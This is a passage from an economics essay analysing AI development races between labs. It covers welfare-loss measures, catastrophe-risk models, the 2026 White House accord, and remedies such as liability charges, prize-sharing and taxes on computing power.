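For the winner, the race is better than a world without AI only if the head start is more than about 2.3. As the teams get closer, the price of anarchy grows without limit, so it has no bound like the 4/3 bound for traffic. The welfare loss levels off below 6.70, because the worst a race can do is kill everyone. Between the last two rows, the price of anarchy rises about 18-fold, while the welfare loss rises by only about a third. The welfare loss is the better guide here, because the chance of survival was already down to 5 percent.

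The figures also depend on a questionable assumption in the draft. When Currie calculates whether the trailing team would overtake, he gives it no extra growth from the 1.8 years of AI use it needs to catch up. If those years raised consumption like any others, overtaking would be more tempting and the leader would have to go further to prevent it. AI use in the race would then be about 239, the chance of survival 9 percent and the price of anarchy 2.4. The race is worse than having no AI under either assumption, but I would not quote the 1.36 without mentioning Currie's.

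### A race in which the ratio fails

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, written in 2025 and revised in May 2026, models two rivals who each decide whether to be the first to deploy human-level AI. If the system is safe, the first mover gets its whole value V; if not, both suffer the catastrophe. Let the cost of deployment, I, be 10, the probability of safety, π, 90 percent, and each rival's loss, D, 100. The expected loss from a catastrophe is then 10 for each rival, so the expected payoffs are

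first mover: 0.9V − 10 − 10,

other rival: −10.

Three different comparisons give three thresholds for V.

| | What deployment has to beat | Formula | Threshold | Joint welfare there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Letting the rival deploy | I/π | 11.1 | −20 |
| Private break-even | Nobody deploying, for the first mover alone | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 22.2 | −10 |
| Planner | Nobody deploying, for both rivals together | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 33.3 | 0 |

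Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A rival who deploys there expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed, but deploys anyway because coming second would be even worse.

When V reaches 11.1, the race leads to deployment and a joint welfare of −20. A planner would wait, for a joint welfare of 0. The price of anarchy is therefore 0 divided by −20, which is zero. A properly defined price of anarchy is never below 1, so taken literally, this value would mean that the race was better than the optimum. If D were 200, joint welfare in the race would be −40 and the ratio would still be zero. The difference in welfare between the two outcomes does reflect the larger loss, rising from 20 to 40.

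Adding the rivals' existing wealth to their payoffs can make the ratio positive, but the ratio can then take almost any value. If each starts with wealth of 15, joint welfare is 30 if both wait and 10 if they race, so the ratio is 3. If each starts with 100, the totals are 200 and 180, and the ratio is 1.11. The loss is 20 in both cases. Currie's model avoids this problem because its zero stands for death and all its outcomes are better than certain death.

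Even the difference probably understates the loss. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but derives the planner's threshold by comparing deploying now with never deploying, although a planner could also deploy later. Suppose V is 40, which is above all three thresholds. Deploying now yields a joint welfare of 6. If waiting raised the probability of safety to 99 percent and left V unchanged, deploying later would yield 27.6 before any discount for the delay. The planner's threshold is therefore the point at which deploying becomes better than never deploying, which can be well before the best time to deploy. Tan says his thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves the optimal timing to future work.

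### Why the shared loss cancels

The race threshold in Tan's table does not depend on D, so the rivals would still deploy at 11.1 if a catastrophe's harm to each of them were 1,000 or a million instead of 100. Tan takes this to mean that no catastrophe is large enough to deter the race. The other two thresholds rise with D, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which the rivals deploy against their joint interest.

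The algebra is simple. Each rival compares going first with coming second, and the expected loss of 10 is in both payoffs:

0.9V − 10 − 10 = −10.

The second payoff includes D because Tan assumes that if one rival holds back, the other deploys with the same chance of causing a catastrophe. Restraint then gives up the prize without making anyone safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. In that case, waiting is worth 0 instead of −10, and the threshold is 22.2 and rises with D.

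Between these two cases, let q be the probability that the rival deploys if you don't. Waiting then costs q(1 − π)D on average, and the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose D is 1,000. If the rival is certain to deploy, the threshold is 11.1, as before. With a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back too, the threshold doubles to 22.2, and at even odds it is 66.7. The loss cancels completely only when q is 1. If the catastrophe is large enough, even a small chance that the rival would also hold back is a strong deterrent.

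Other models make different assumptions about the rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms see at once when a competitor stops. At a certain level of technology, if either of the two firms stops, the other does too, and because both foresee this, neither goes further. Tan also discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He attributes the difference to timing, because the study models a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his game the rival is already accelerating.

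I find Tan's assumption reasonable for the last days before a deployment that the rival can't observe. I find it much less convincing for decisions about training or investment that take months or years, because the rival may find out and respond. Which case applies depends on monitoring and trust, and can't be determined from the algebra.

The cancellation also requires both rivals to be equally safe. Suppose you think your own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and your rival's only 85 percent. Your expected loss from coming second is then 15, so you deploy once V reaches 5.6. If D doubles to 200, the threshold falls to zero, and you would pay 10 to deploy a worthless system just to keep your rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". The shared loss affects the decision again, but it speeds up deployment, especially for those who fear a catastrophe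 most. If both rivals think they are the safer one, as AI companies often do, both have this motive, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan then calculates how much liability or sharing of the prize would raise the race threshold to the planner's. Those results also assume that the rival won't hold back.

### How to report the loss

A ratio is suitable only if every outcome it compares is positive and zero on the scale has a fixed meaning, such as no travel time or certain death. Even then, it can exaggerate changes when welfare at the equilibrium is close to zero. *Cities at Play* (2026), which models people choosing where to live, gives an example where the optimum is worth 1 + δ and the equilibrium 2δ, for small δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the price of anarchy from about 50 to 500, while the difference rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. I would report the difference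 in every case and add the ratio where it is suitable.

A difference should be expressed in a unit that readers can picture. In Currie's race, the winner's loss compared with having no AI is 1.07, a number that is hard to interpret on its own. It can be expressed as an 18 percent chance of extinction, or as a permanent cut of about two-thirds in today's consumption. The consumption figure depends more on log utility, which may not describe how people would feel about so large a cut.

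The choice of equilibrium can matter more than any of this. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players decide how tightly to restrict a technology that may destroy them all. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a prize, and the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. No restriction is always an equilibrium, because if your rival is completely reckless, caution reduces your chance of winning and makes nobody safer. More careful equilibria may also exist.

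Polborn's numerical example shows how far apart the equilibria can be. Two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe, so each gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without the prize and 0.1 for winning it. When looser restrictions confer a moderate advantage, his formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent in the best equilibrium. The worst equilibrium has no restrictions. If the risk there is 50 percent, the players' combined payoff is −0.95, compared with −0.04 in the best equilibrium. Someone wins the prize whenever there is no catastrophe, so a planner would keep the risk as close to zero as possible, for a total of 0.1. The loss from rivalry is therefore 0.14 in the best equilibrium and 1.05 in the worst, and the ratio of the equilibrium total to the planner's is negative in both.

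Polborn thinks that players might settle on the best equilibrium, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued for similar games. In that case the relevant loss is 0.14, and 1.05 is the loss if trust breaks down. But if looser restrictions give a much greater advantage, the risk is 42 percent even in the best equilibrium, and the loss is 0.88. With figures for both equilibria, a government can see whether it would be enough to get the developers to trust each other, or whether it has to change what they gain by racing.

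Anyone reporting the loss should also state what zero means and who is counted. In Tan's game, zero means that nobody deploys, while in Polborn's it means surviving without the prize, so one can't compare Tan's loss of 20 with Polborn's loss of 1.05. Tan's 20 also covers only the two rivals. Counting 98 bystanders who would share the danger but not the gains raises the loss to 1,000, even though the rivals behave as before.

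## Tracing the loss to its causes

To decide how to reduce the loss from rivalry, a government needs to know what causes it as well as how large it is. AI labs might race because each bears only part of the danger it creates, which would be a reason to hold them accountable for more of it. Or they might race because the market rewards whichever lab arrives first, which would be a reason to shrink or share the prize. Gan tries to separate these causes by modeling a race between three labs, removing one cause at a time, and comparing each result with the pace that would be best for the three labs together.

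### A race through a dangerous period

Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab can use it to serve customers, make its AI more capable, or study how to make AI safer. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Progress accelerates because AI helps with the research. If the labs put half of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in about the last three months.

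The danger is that AI fails catastrophically or escapes human control. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and this part builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Labs that slow down therefore know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer there, while the hazard from use builds up.

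Gan sums the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower H by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raise it by nearly 0.03 through extra exposure. The net reduction is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. This would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

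A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. If there is none, each lab keeps the ordinary value of its business, and one of them also wins a prize three times as large, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning the prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, compared with one in three if all three are level. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

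### Why a racing lab refuses to wait

Let V be the amount by which H falls if all three labs arrive one month later. Under a common rule, the labs all wait together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes and the only loss is that every reward comes a month later. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay reduces what each lab expects to get by 0.25 percent. The labs as a group should therefore accept another month of delay whenever V is at least 0.25 percent.

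A lab that waits alone also loses 0.25 percent because the reward comes later, and it falls behind its rivals. A month's delay lowers its chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. If the ordinary value of its business is 1, the prize is worth 3. Without the delay, the lab could expect 2, with 1 from its business and 1 from a one-in-three chance of the prize. The lower chance reduces this by 0.05, or 2.5 percent, which brings the total loss from waiting to 2.75 percent.

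The lab also gets less safety for its trouble. The other two labs carry on as before, so H falls by only a third of V. The lab will wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V has to be at least 8.25 percent, or 33 times as much as under the common rule. Gan's general condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the proportional gain in a lab's odds from a month's lead, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = one-half, the threshold has three parts.

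| Reason for refusing to wait | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| The reward comes later, which also matters under a common rule | 0.25 |
| The lab ignores the hazard to its two rivals | 0.50 |
| The lab would lose ground in the contest for the prize | 7.50 |
| Total, which Gan rounds to 8.3 | 8.25 |

In Tan's model, the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter either rival, because if one held back, the other would deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster. Each of Gan's three labs creates a separate part of the danger, so a lab that slows down alone makes itself safer, but only by a third as much as if the other two slowed down too.

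### Removing one cause at a time

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause. To remove the contest, he makes the prize a lottery in which arriving early doesn't help. To remove the hazard externality, he makes each lab count the full harm from its own research, which a law might achieve by making the lab compensate the others. Gan reports all the results except the 37 months, which follows from his formula for arrival dates.

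| | V needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a research share of 0.06 percent, because the labs' total computing power grows fast. It doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs have almost 2,900 times as much as when they started, and 0.06 percent of that is more than their entire initial computing power.

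The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, but the share of this gap attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If Gan instead removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

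The order matters because one cause multiplies the other. The contest adds 2.5 percent to the 0.25 percent that a lab gains by arriving a month earlier, and ignoring the hazard to rivals triples whatever the lab gains. Ignoring the hazard would by itself raise 0.25 percent to 0.75, and the contest would by itself raise it to 2.75, but together they raise it to 8.25. It therefore makes little sense to ask which cause is responsible for most of the race. The probabilities that remain after each remedy are more useful for policy. They are 12 percent without the contest and 33 percent without the externality.

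### A lower estimate of the danger

The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent. Another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave that probability in 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

| Probability of catastrophe in the race | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
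| V needed before a racing lab accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap that the contest explains if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that it explains if it goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

A racing lab still requires almost seven times as large a hazard cut as the common rule does, so the race remains much too fast for the labs' own good. But the contest now explains less than half of the gap on average. If the contest is removed first, its share falls to 58 percent when the assumed danger is 20 percent, to 35 percent when it is 15 percent, and to zero at about 11.8 percent. Below that, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make labs race at the assumed speed or faster. Surveys of AI researchers have given median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than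 theirs because he assumes that developers go through the takeoff period at full speed, while the researchers were also considering slower or safer paths.

The contest's share changes this much because Gan doesn't measure how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. He assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the reward at the level that would make them choose to do so. In the 75 percent case, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. In the 25 percent case, it multiplies them by only about 1.1, although nothing about customers or markets has changed. If the multiplier stayed at 2.5, the labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. The "contest" is therefore the part of the assumed racing speed that the other causes don't account for.

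Impatience, rather than the contest, could explain some of the loss. Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year suits a secure company better than one that has to keep raising money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a leaked filing showed that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. If labs discount the future at 1 percent a month, the threshold of 8.25 consists of 1 for discounting, 2 for the hazard externality and 5.25 for the contest. At 2.75 percent a month, or almost 40 percent a year, discounting and the hazard externality account for the whole threshold. This matters for policy because sharing the prize would not reduce a lab's need for money.

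### Weakening the contest

In Gan's model, if a month's lead improved a lab's odds of winning by half as much as in the baseline, racing labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. The takeoff period would last 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share of the labs' total value would have almost the same effect. A tax on development could work similarly by making speed more expensive.

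The number of labs matters too. With two labs instead of three, each has one rival to beat and ignores the hazard to only one other company. The V a lab needs before it will wait falls to 5 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. With four labs, the threshold rises to 10.6 percent, the labs go as fast as they can, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. These figures are based on the assumption that extra labs add danger only if the labs also go faster. If every added lab brings its own hazard, each may choose to go more slowly, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

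The most surprising remedy is for every lab to publish its findings about capabilities as soon as it makes them, which would remove both causes. All three labs would work from the same knowledge, so research by one would speed up all of them and give none a lead. When one lab did more research, everyone would arrive earlier and the hazard would rise, each by a third as much as if all three had done more. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink in the same proportion, the lab would make the same comparison as under the common rule, between V and 0.25 percent, and the hazard externality would disappear.

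Open publication might speed research up, since labs would no longer repeat each other's work. The model leaves this effect out, but labs that shared everything and preferred the slower pace could do less research. The practical limits on publication seem more serious. If a lab published everything six months late, its lead would raise its chance of the prize from 33 to about 44 percent, which would bring back much of the contest. It could also keep its best work private. Foreign developers and new companies could use the findings without sharing their own, while Gan holds the number of labs at three. He presents the result as a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, which no group of leading labs practises.

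### When one lab slows down

If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share on its own, the other two lower theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop that is 27 percent of the reduction under a common rule. About 20 of those 27 percentage points come from the lab's own restraint, and the rest from its rivals' response. The fraction is similar for milder restraint, and a lab that alone cuts its research to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of the reduction that all three would achieve by doing so.

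The rivals slow down because a lab with an even chance of the prize gains slightly less from a further lead than a lab with a one-in-three chance. Their response depends on the size of the prize. Near the starting point, where all three labs go at the same speed, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the ordinary value of a lab's business and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small act of restraint doesn't change their speed.

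Gan's payoff formula also shows how much a lab loses by showing restraint. The payoffs below are multiples of the ordinary value of a lab's business, after allowing for discounting and the chance of catastrophe. In each row, one lab may behave differently from the other two.

| | Probability of catastrophe | That lab's payoff | Payoff of each other lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
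| One lab slows down alone | 57% | 0.38 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| One lab breaks the rule and returns to 50% research | 39% | 2.2 | 0.54 | 3.3 |

Restraint by one lab raises the total payoff by about two-thirds and doubles its rivals' expected payoffs. But the restrained lab is about a fifth worse off, because its chance of winning the prize falls to around 1 percent. The total is highest under the common rule, at 3.3 times its level in the race. This ratio is the closest thing in Gan's model to a price of anarchy. Yet each lab could raise its own payoff from 1.6 to 2.2 by breaking the rule while the others kept it. A pledge to follow the rule therefore needs some means of enforcement, even when every lab agrees that the rule is good for it.

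Gan's model probably understates what one lab can achieve by setting an example. Its labs choose a research share only once, so a lab can't offer, as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, to stay slow for as long as the others do. Such conditional restraint only works if each lab can see what the others are doing, and a lab might hide its progress.

### More safety research

A government that can't limit speed might still require more safety research. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 67.5 percent. Raising the share to 25 percent lowers the probability to 53.6 percent, a slightly larger improvement than one lab achieves by slowing down alone.

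The labs undo part of this gain by going faster. When they know more about safety, a month of delay removes less hazard, so they see less reason to wait. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Gan finds the same response when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yields 25 percent more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but the labs speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, speeding up cancels as much as a third of the gain.

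Safety research still helps, since the labs never offset all of its benefit. It also works well alongside a limit on speed. With a safety share of 25 percent, a common rule brings the probability of catastrophe down to 4.1 percent. One weakness of these results is that Gan imposes the safety shares. Unlike real labs, which need revenue from customers, his labs earn nothing from them during the takeoff period, so they would move all their customer computing into safety research if they could choose.

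### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", covers safety controls but not speed. In the first of its four layers, a company uses internal controls to track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The other three layers are checks on that work.

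The signatories promise less than the subtitle suggests. They say they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He argues that the accord doesn't compel the companies to change their behaviour, and that it is less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Gan quotes a firmer phrase from the accord, "committed to doing this", but adds that the companies don't have to publish their audit results.

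Londono (2026) views the accord more favorably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls it a positive step in many ways and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Gan's model supports part of each view. If the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the accord would reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. But each lab would still gain as much by arriving early, so the race would continue. Writing the four layers into law would not change that. A law that let auditors hold back dangerous models at every lab would be different, because it would limit speed as well.

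The promise to hold regular meetings may matter more for speed than the audits. Companies could use the meetings to discuss a common limit on the pace of research, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a hint that federal enforcers would ignore such an agreement, but he considers this unclear. Gan notes that the Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint standards instead of banning them outright. He suggests treating a limit on the pace of research differently from an agreement on prices or output. Even with permission, the companies would be tempted to break the limit.

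### Whose optimum this is

Gan's common rule is best for three companies, but a social planner might want a different pace. Jones's model gives a rough estimate of the difference. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, a month's delay costs people about 0.8 percent of their consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that loss equals 0.14 percent of their welfare. Jones's planner would wait another month to cut the hazard by as little as 0.14 percent, while the companies under a common rule would need a cut of 0.25 percent.

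Health benefits from AI would make the planner slightly less patient. If AI halved a death rate of 1 percent a year, a month's delay would also mean the deaths of about 0.04 percent of the population, which raises the planner's threshold to about 0.18 percent. AI would have to bring growth of around 600 percent a year to make the planner as unwilling to wait as a racing lab in the 75 percent case, and about 120 percent in the 25 percent case. So although the labs' joint optimum is not a social optimum, counting everyone else's interests makes the race look worse in all but the most extreme growth scenarios.

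The model's other inputs are harder to defend, and some conclusions depend on them completely. The common rule's 69 months and 6 percent are results of a scenario, not forecasts. The claim that the contest explains 91 percent of the gap is also fragile, because it changes with the order in which the causes are removed and with the assumed danger. It does hold up when Gan assumes that racing labs put 25 or 75 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50.

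Labs also choose the assumed 50 percent only if the takeoff period would last at least about 13 months at full speed. If it is shorter, no reward for arriving early makes them choose 50 percent, because each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that hurrying through greatly reduces exposure. A lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would then do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as it can.

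The case for delay depends on safety research. If the labs learned nothing from it, a month's delay would only prolong their exposure, V would be negative at any speed, and they would not slow down even under the common rule. Someone who doubts that a slower pace would produce useful safety knowledge has a good reason to reject Gan's common rule, whatever they think about competition.

If delay does make AI safer, the conclusion that one lab can't do much alone is more robust than the 27 percent figure. A lab that creates a third of the hazard can remove at most that third, unless its rivals respond. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe and no response from the rivals, one lab's restraint achieves about 31 percent of what the common rule would. The finding that the accord leaves the race in place doesn't depend on the calibration, because the accord neither limits speed nor changes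 what a lab gains by arriving first.

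## Setting a tax or liability charge from the optimum

A Pigouvian tax, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is a charge meant to make a decision-maker count the harm it does to others. Someone who has calculated a planner's optimum for AI could use it to set such a charge, then let each developer choose its own speed. A law that makes developers liable for damage could have the same effect. The right charge is harder to find in an AI race than in Pigou's own examples, such as factory smoke, because developers also compete for a prize and because nobody could collect payment after extinction.

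### Pigou's rule

Suppose a company chooses how many units of computing power, x, to use for risky research. One more unit earns the company 12 − x, which falls as good projects run out, and does x/2 of harm to other people. Without a charge, the company stops at x = 12, where another unit earns nothing. A planner would also count the harm and stop where 12 − x = x/2, at x = 8. If the government charges t per unit, the company stops where 12 − x = t. The government can therefore get the company to stop at 8 units by charging 4 per unit, which equals the harm one more unit does at that point.

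The charge should equal the marginal harm to others at the optimum. The marginal harm at the company's present position is 6, and a charge of 6 would make the company cut back too far, to 6 units. The mistake loses little in this example. The company's earnings minus the harm come to 36 without a charge, 45 with a charge of 6 and 48 at the optimum. The government could correct the charge by measuring the harm again after each change. The charge would go from 6 to 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and gradually settle at 4. This kind of trial and error is impossible when the harm is human extinction.

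Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey the taxes that governments could levy on AI and the objections to them. One objection is that companies may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. This isn't a problem if the charge covers the full harm, because the planner would also allow an activity that still benefits the company after it pays. A more serious objection is that governments often can't estimate marginal harm. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative".

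Pigou's rule also assumes that the company has no other reason to make the wrong choice. James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist may already produce too little, so taxing its pollution can make things worse. AI developers have the opposite problem, because the race already makes them go too fast.

### Why charging for the rival's loss is not enough

In the game from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, let deployment cost 10, the chance of safety be 90 percent, and a catastrophe cost each of the two rivals 100. The race leads to deployment once the prize is worth 11.1, while a planner would wait until it is worth 33.3. Pigou's rule seems to require a charge of 100, the harm to the rival, payable if the system turns out to be unsafe. With a charge L, the race threshold becomes

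(I + (1 − π)L)/π,

where I is the cost of deployment and π the chance of safety. A charge of 100 raises the threshold only to 22.2. Reaching 33.3 takes a charge of 200.

The extra 100 is the developer's own loss. Pigou's rule leaves it out because a company normally takes its own losses into account. In this race, that loss cancels out of the developer's decision because the rival would deploy anyway, so the charge has to include both losses. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

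The doubling depends on what the rival would do. If the rival would deploy with probability q, which a regulator can't observe, the charge that reaches the planner's threshold is (1 + q) times the loss to each rival. That charge is 100 if the rival would certainly hold back, 150 at even odds and 200 if the rival would certainly deploy.

Paying the money to the rival instead of the government avoids this difficulty. Suppose a developer that causes a catastrophe owes its rival 100 in damages. A developer that comes second then loses nothing on average, because the damages make up for its loss. Going first is worth 0.9V − 30, where V is the prize and 30 is the sum of the deployment cost, the developer's own expected loss and the expected damages. The threshold is therefore 33.3, whatever the rival would do. Damages of 100 achieve as much as a tax of 200 because a developer that holds back now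 avoids the loss as well as the bill. If the catastrophe also harms bystanders, the developer has to compensate them too.

### Sharing the prize

Tan also considers giving the loser a share S of the prize, which raises the race threshold to

I/((1 − 2S)π).

With S at one third, the threshold is again 33.3. There, the prize is worth 30 after allowing for the 10 percent chance of failure. The winner gets 20 and the loser 10, so going first brings only 10 more than coming second, which just covers the cost of deployment. The race has slowed because winning matters less, even though nobody has paid for any harm.

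The two remedies respond differently to better safety. If research raises the chance of safety to 99 percent, the planner's threshold falls to 12.1. With a charge of 200, the race threshold also falls to 12.1, because the developer is less likely to have to pay. With a one-third share, the race threshold stays at 30.3, which delays a system that the planner would deploy. With an equal split, nobody would pay to deploy first, however safe and valuable the system was.

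Prize-sharing has an advantage when the possible loss is enormous. If each rival would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the charge has to be 2,000, while the share rises only from 33 to 48 percent. But small errors in the share then change the threshold a lot. The planner's threshold is 233, while a share of 45 percent gives 111 and a share of 49 percent gives 556. Combining the remedies allows both the charge and the share to be smaller. In the original example, a charge of 100 and a one-sixth share together reach the planner's threshold of 33.3.

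Tan suggests dividing the prize through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits. But his game gives the winner decisive power over the loser, so the winner could break the promise. The clause would need some guarantee that still holds after the race.

### A charge on speed

Gan's race between three labs allows a similar calculation. His paper contains no tax, so the charges below are new calculations from his conditions.

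A lab that is level with its rivals gains 2.75 percent of its expected payoff by arriving a month earlier, but counts only a third of V, the hazard that the month adds. At the pace of the common rule, a third of V is 0.08 percent. To make a lab stop there by itself, the charge has to take away the difference, about 2.67 percent of its expected payoff for each month saved. In general, the charge is

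((N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π)/N,

in the notation of Gan's condition for a racing lab, where π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. For a lab that expected to gain $100 billion, it would be about $2.7 billion a month.

Only 0.17 of the 2.67 is for the hazard to the other two labs. The remaining 2.5 is for the contest, because a lab that gets ahead improves its chance of the prize by reducing its rivals' chances. Pigou's rule therefore still works if "harm to others" includes that loss. Economists don't normally want to tax a company for winning customers from a competitor, since the customers benefit. Gan's model leaves that benefit out, so a government setting a real charge would have to subtract the public's gain from getting better AI sooner.

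| Charge per month saved | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.17% | about 40% | about 19 months | about 72% |
| 1.25% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 1.83% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 2.50% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.67% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for 0.17 percent are interpolations between Gan's results. In every row, the charge applies only to months before the arrival date shown. Without this cut-off, a lab facing the full charge could give up on the prize and, for every month it delayed, save 2.67 percent and lose only 0.25 percent to discounting.

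A flat charge for the uncounted hazard alone, 0.17 percent, barely slows the race. It is small because Pigou's rule bases the charge on the hazard at the optimum, where the labs are going slowly and another month of speed adds little danger. A charge that tracks the actual hazard works much better. It starts at 5.5 percent a month, two-thirds of the 8.25 percent hazard at racing speed, and falls as the labs slow down. They stop slowing down when the charge reaches 1.83 percent, which leaves a 33 percent probability of catastrophe.

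The full charge hardly depends on whose optimum the government uses. Jones's planner, who counts everyone, would wait a month for a hazard cut of 0.14 percent instead of 0.25, but using that figure raises the charge only from 2.67 to 2.70 percent. The charge depends far more on the estimate of the contest. In Gan's alternative scenario, where racing brings a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the labs gain much less from a lead and the full charge is about 0.5 percent. A charge that tracks the hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe in that scenario from 25 to about 8 percent.

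### What to tax

A tax office can't observe how many months a lab has saved. It can observe purchases of computing power, but a tax on those also makes safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, dearer computing power makes a disaster less likely only if

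θ > α/β.

Here α is the percentage by which the odds of safety rise when a developer uses 1 percent more computing power for safety, and β is the corresponding figure for performance. θ is the percentage by which the odds of safety fall when performance rises by 1 percent.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 9 to 1, and a tax makes a developer halve both kinds of research. If θ is 1.5, the chance of safety rises from 90 to about 91.5 percent, because the weaker system is so much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 88 percent, because the lost safety research matters more. The condition is based on many numerical solutions of the model, not a formal proof, and it is unclear whether real AI meets it. Jensen and colleagues took their evidence on how safety improves with computing power from benchmarks published in 2021 and 2022, which are a poor guide to loss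 of control over today's systems.

Charging developers different prices can also have surprising effects. In the same model, a small discount for one developer can make disaster more likely, but a large enough discount makes it very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer has room to be careful. As Jensen and colleagues point out, the result for large discounts assumes that the favoured developer wants performance only in order to win. A developer that also wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might spend the discount on performance.

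Taxing only capability research would avoid harming safety research, but both use the same chips, and companies would have an incentive to relabel capability projects as safety research. Faivre and Cen suggest that tax credits could reward companies for meeting safety benchmarks, though companies may game the benchmarks too. Faivre and Cen favour taxing close to development when the harm is hard to reverse, and taxing use when the harm grows with use.

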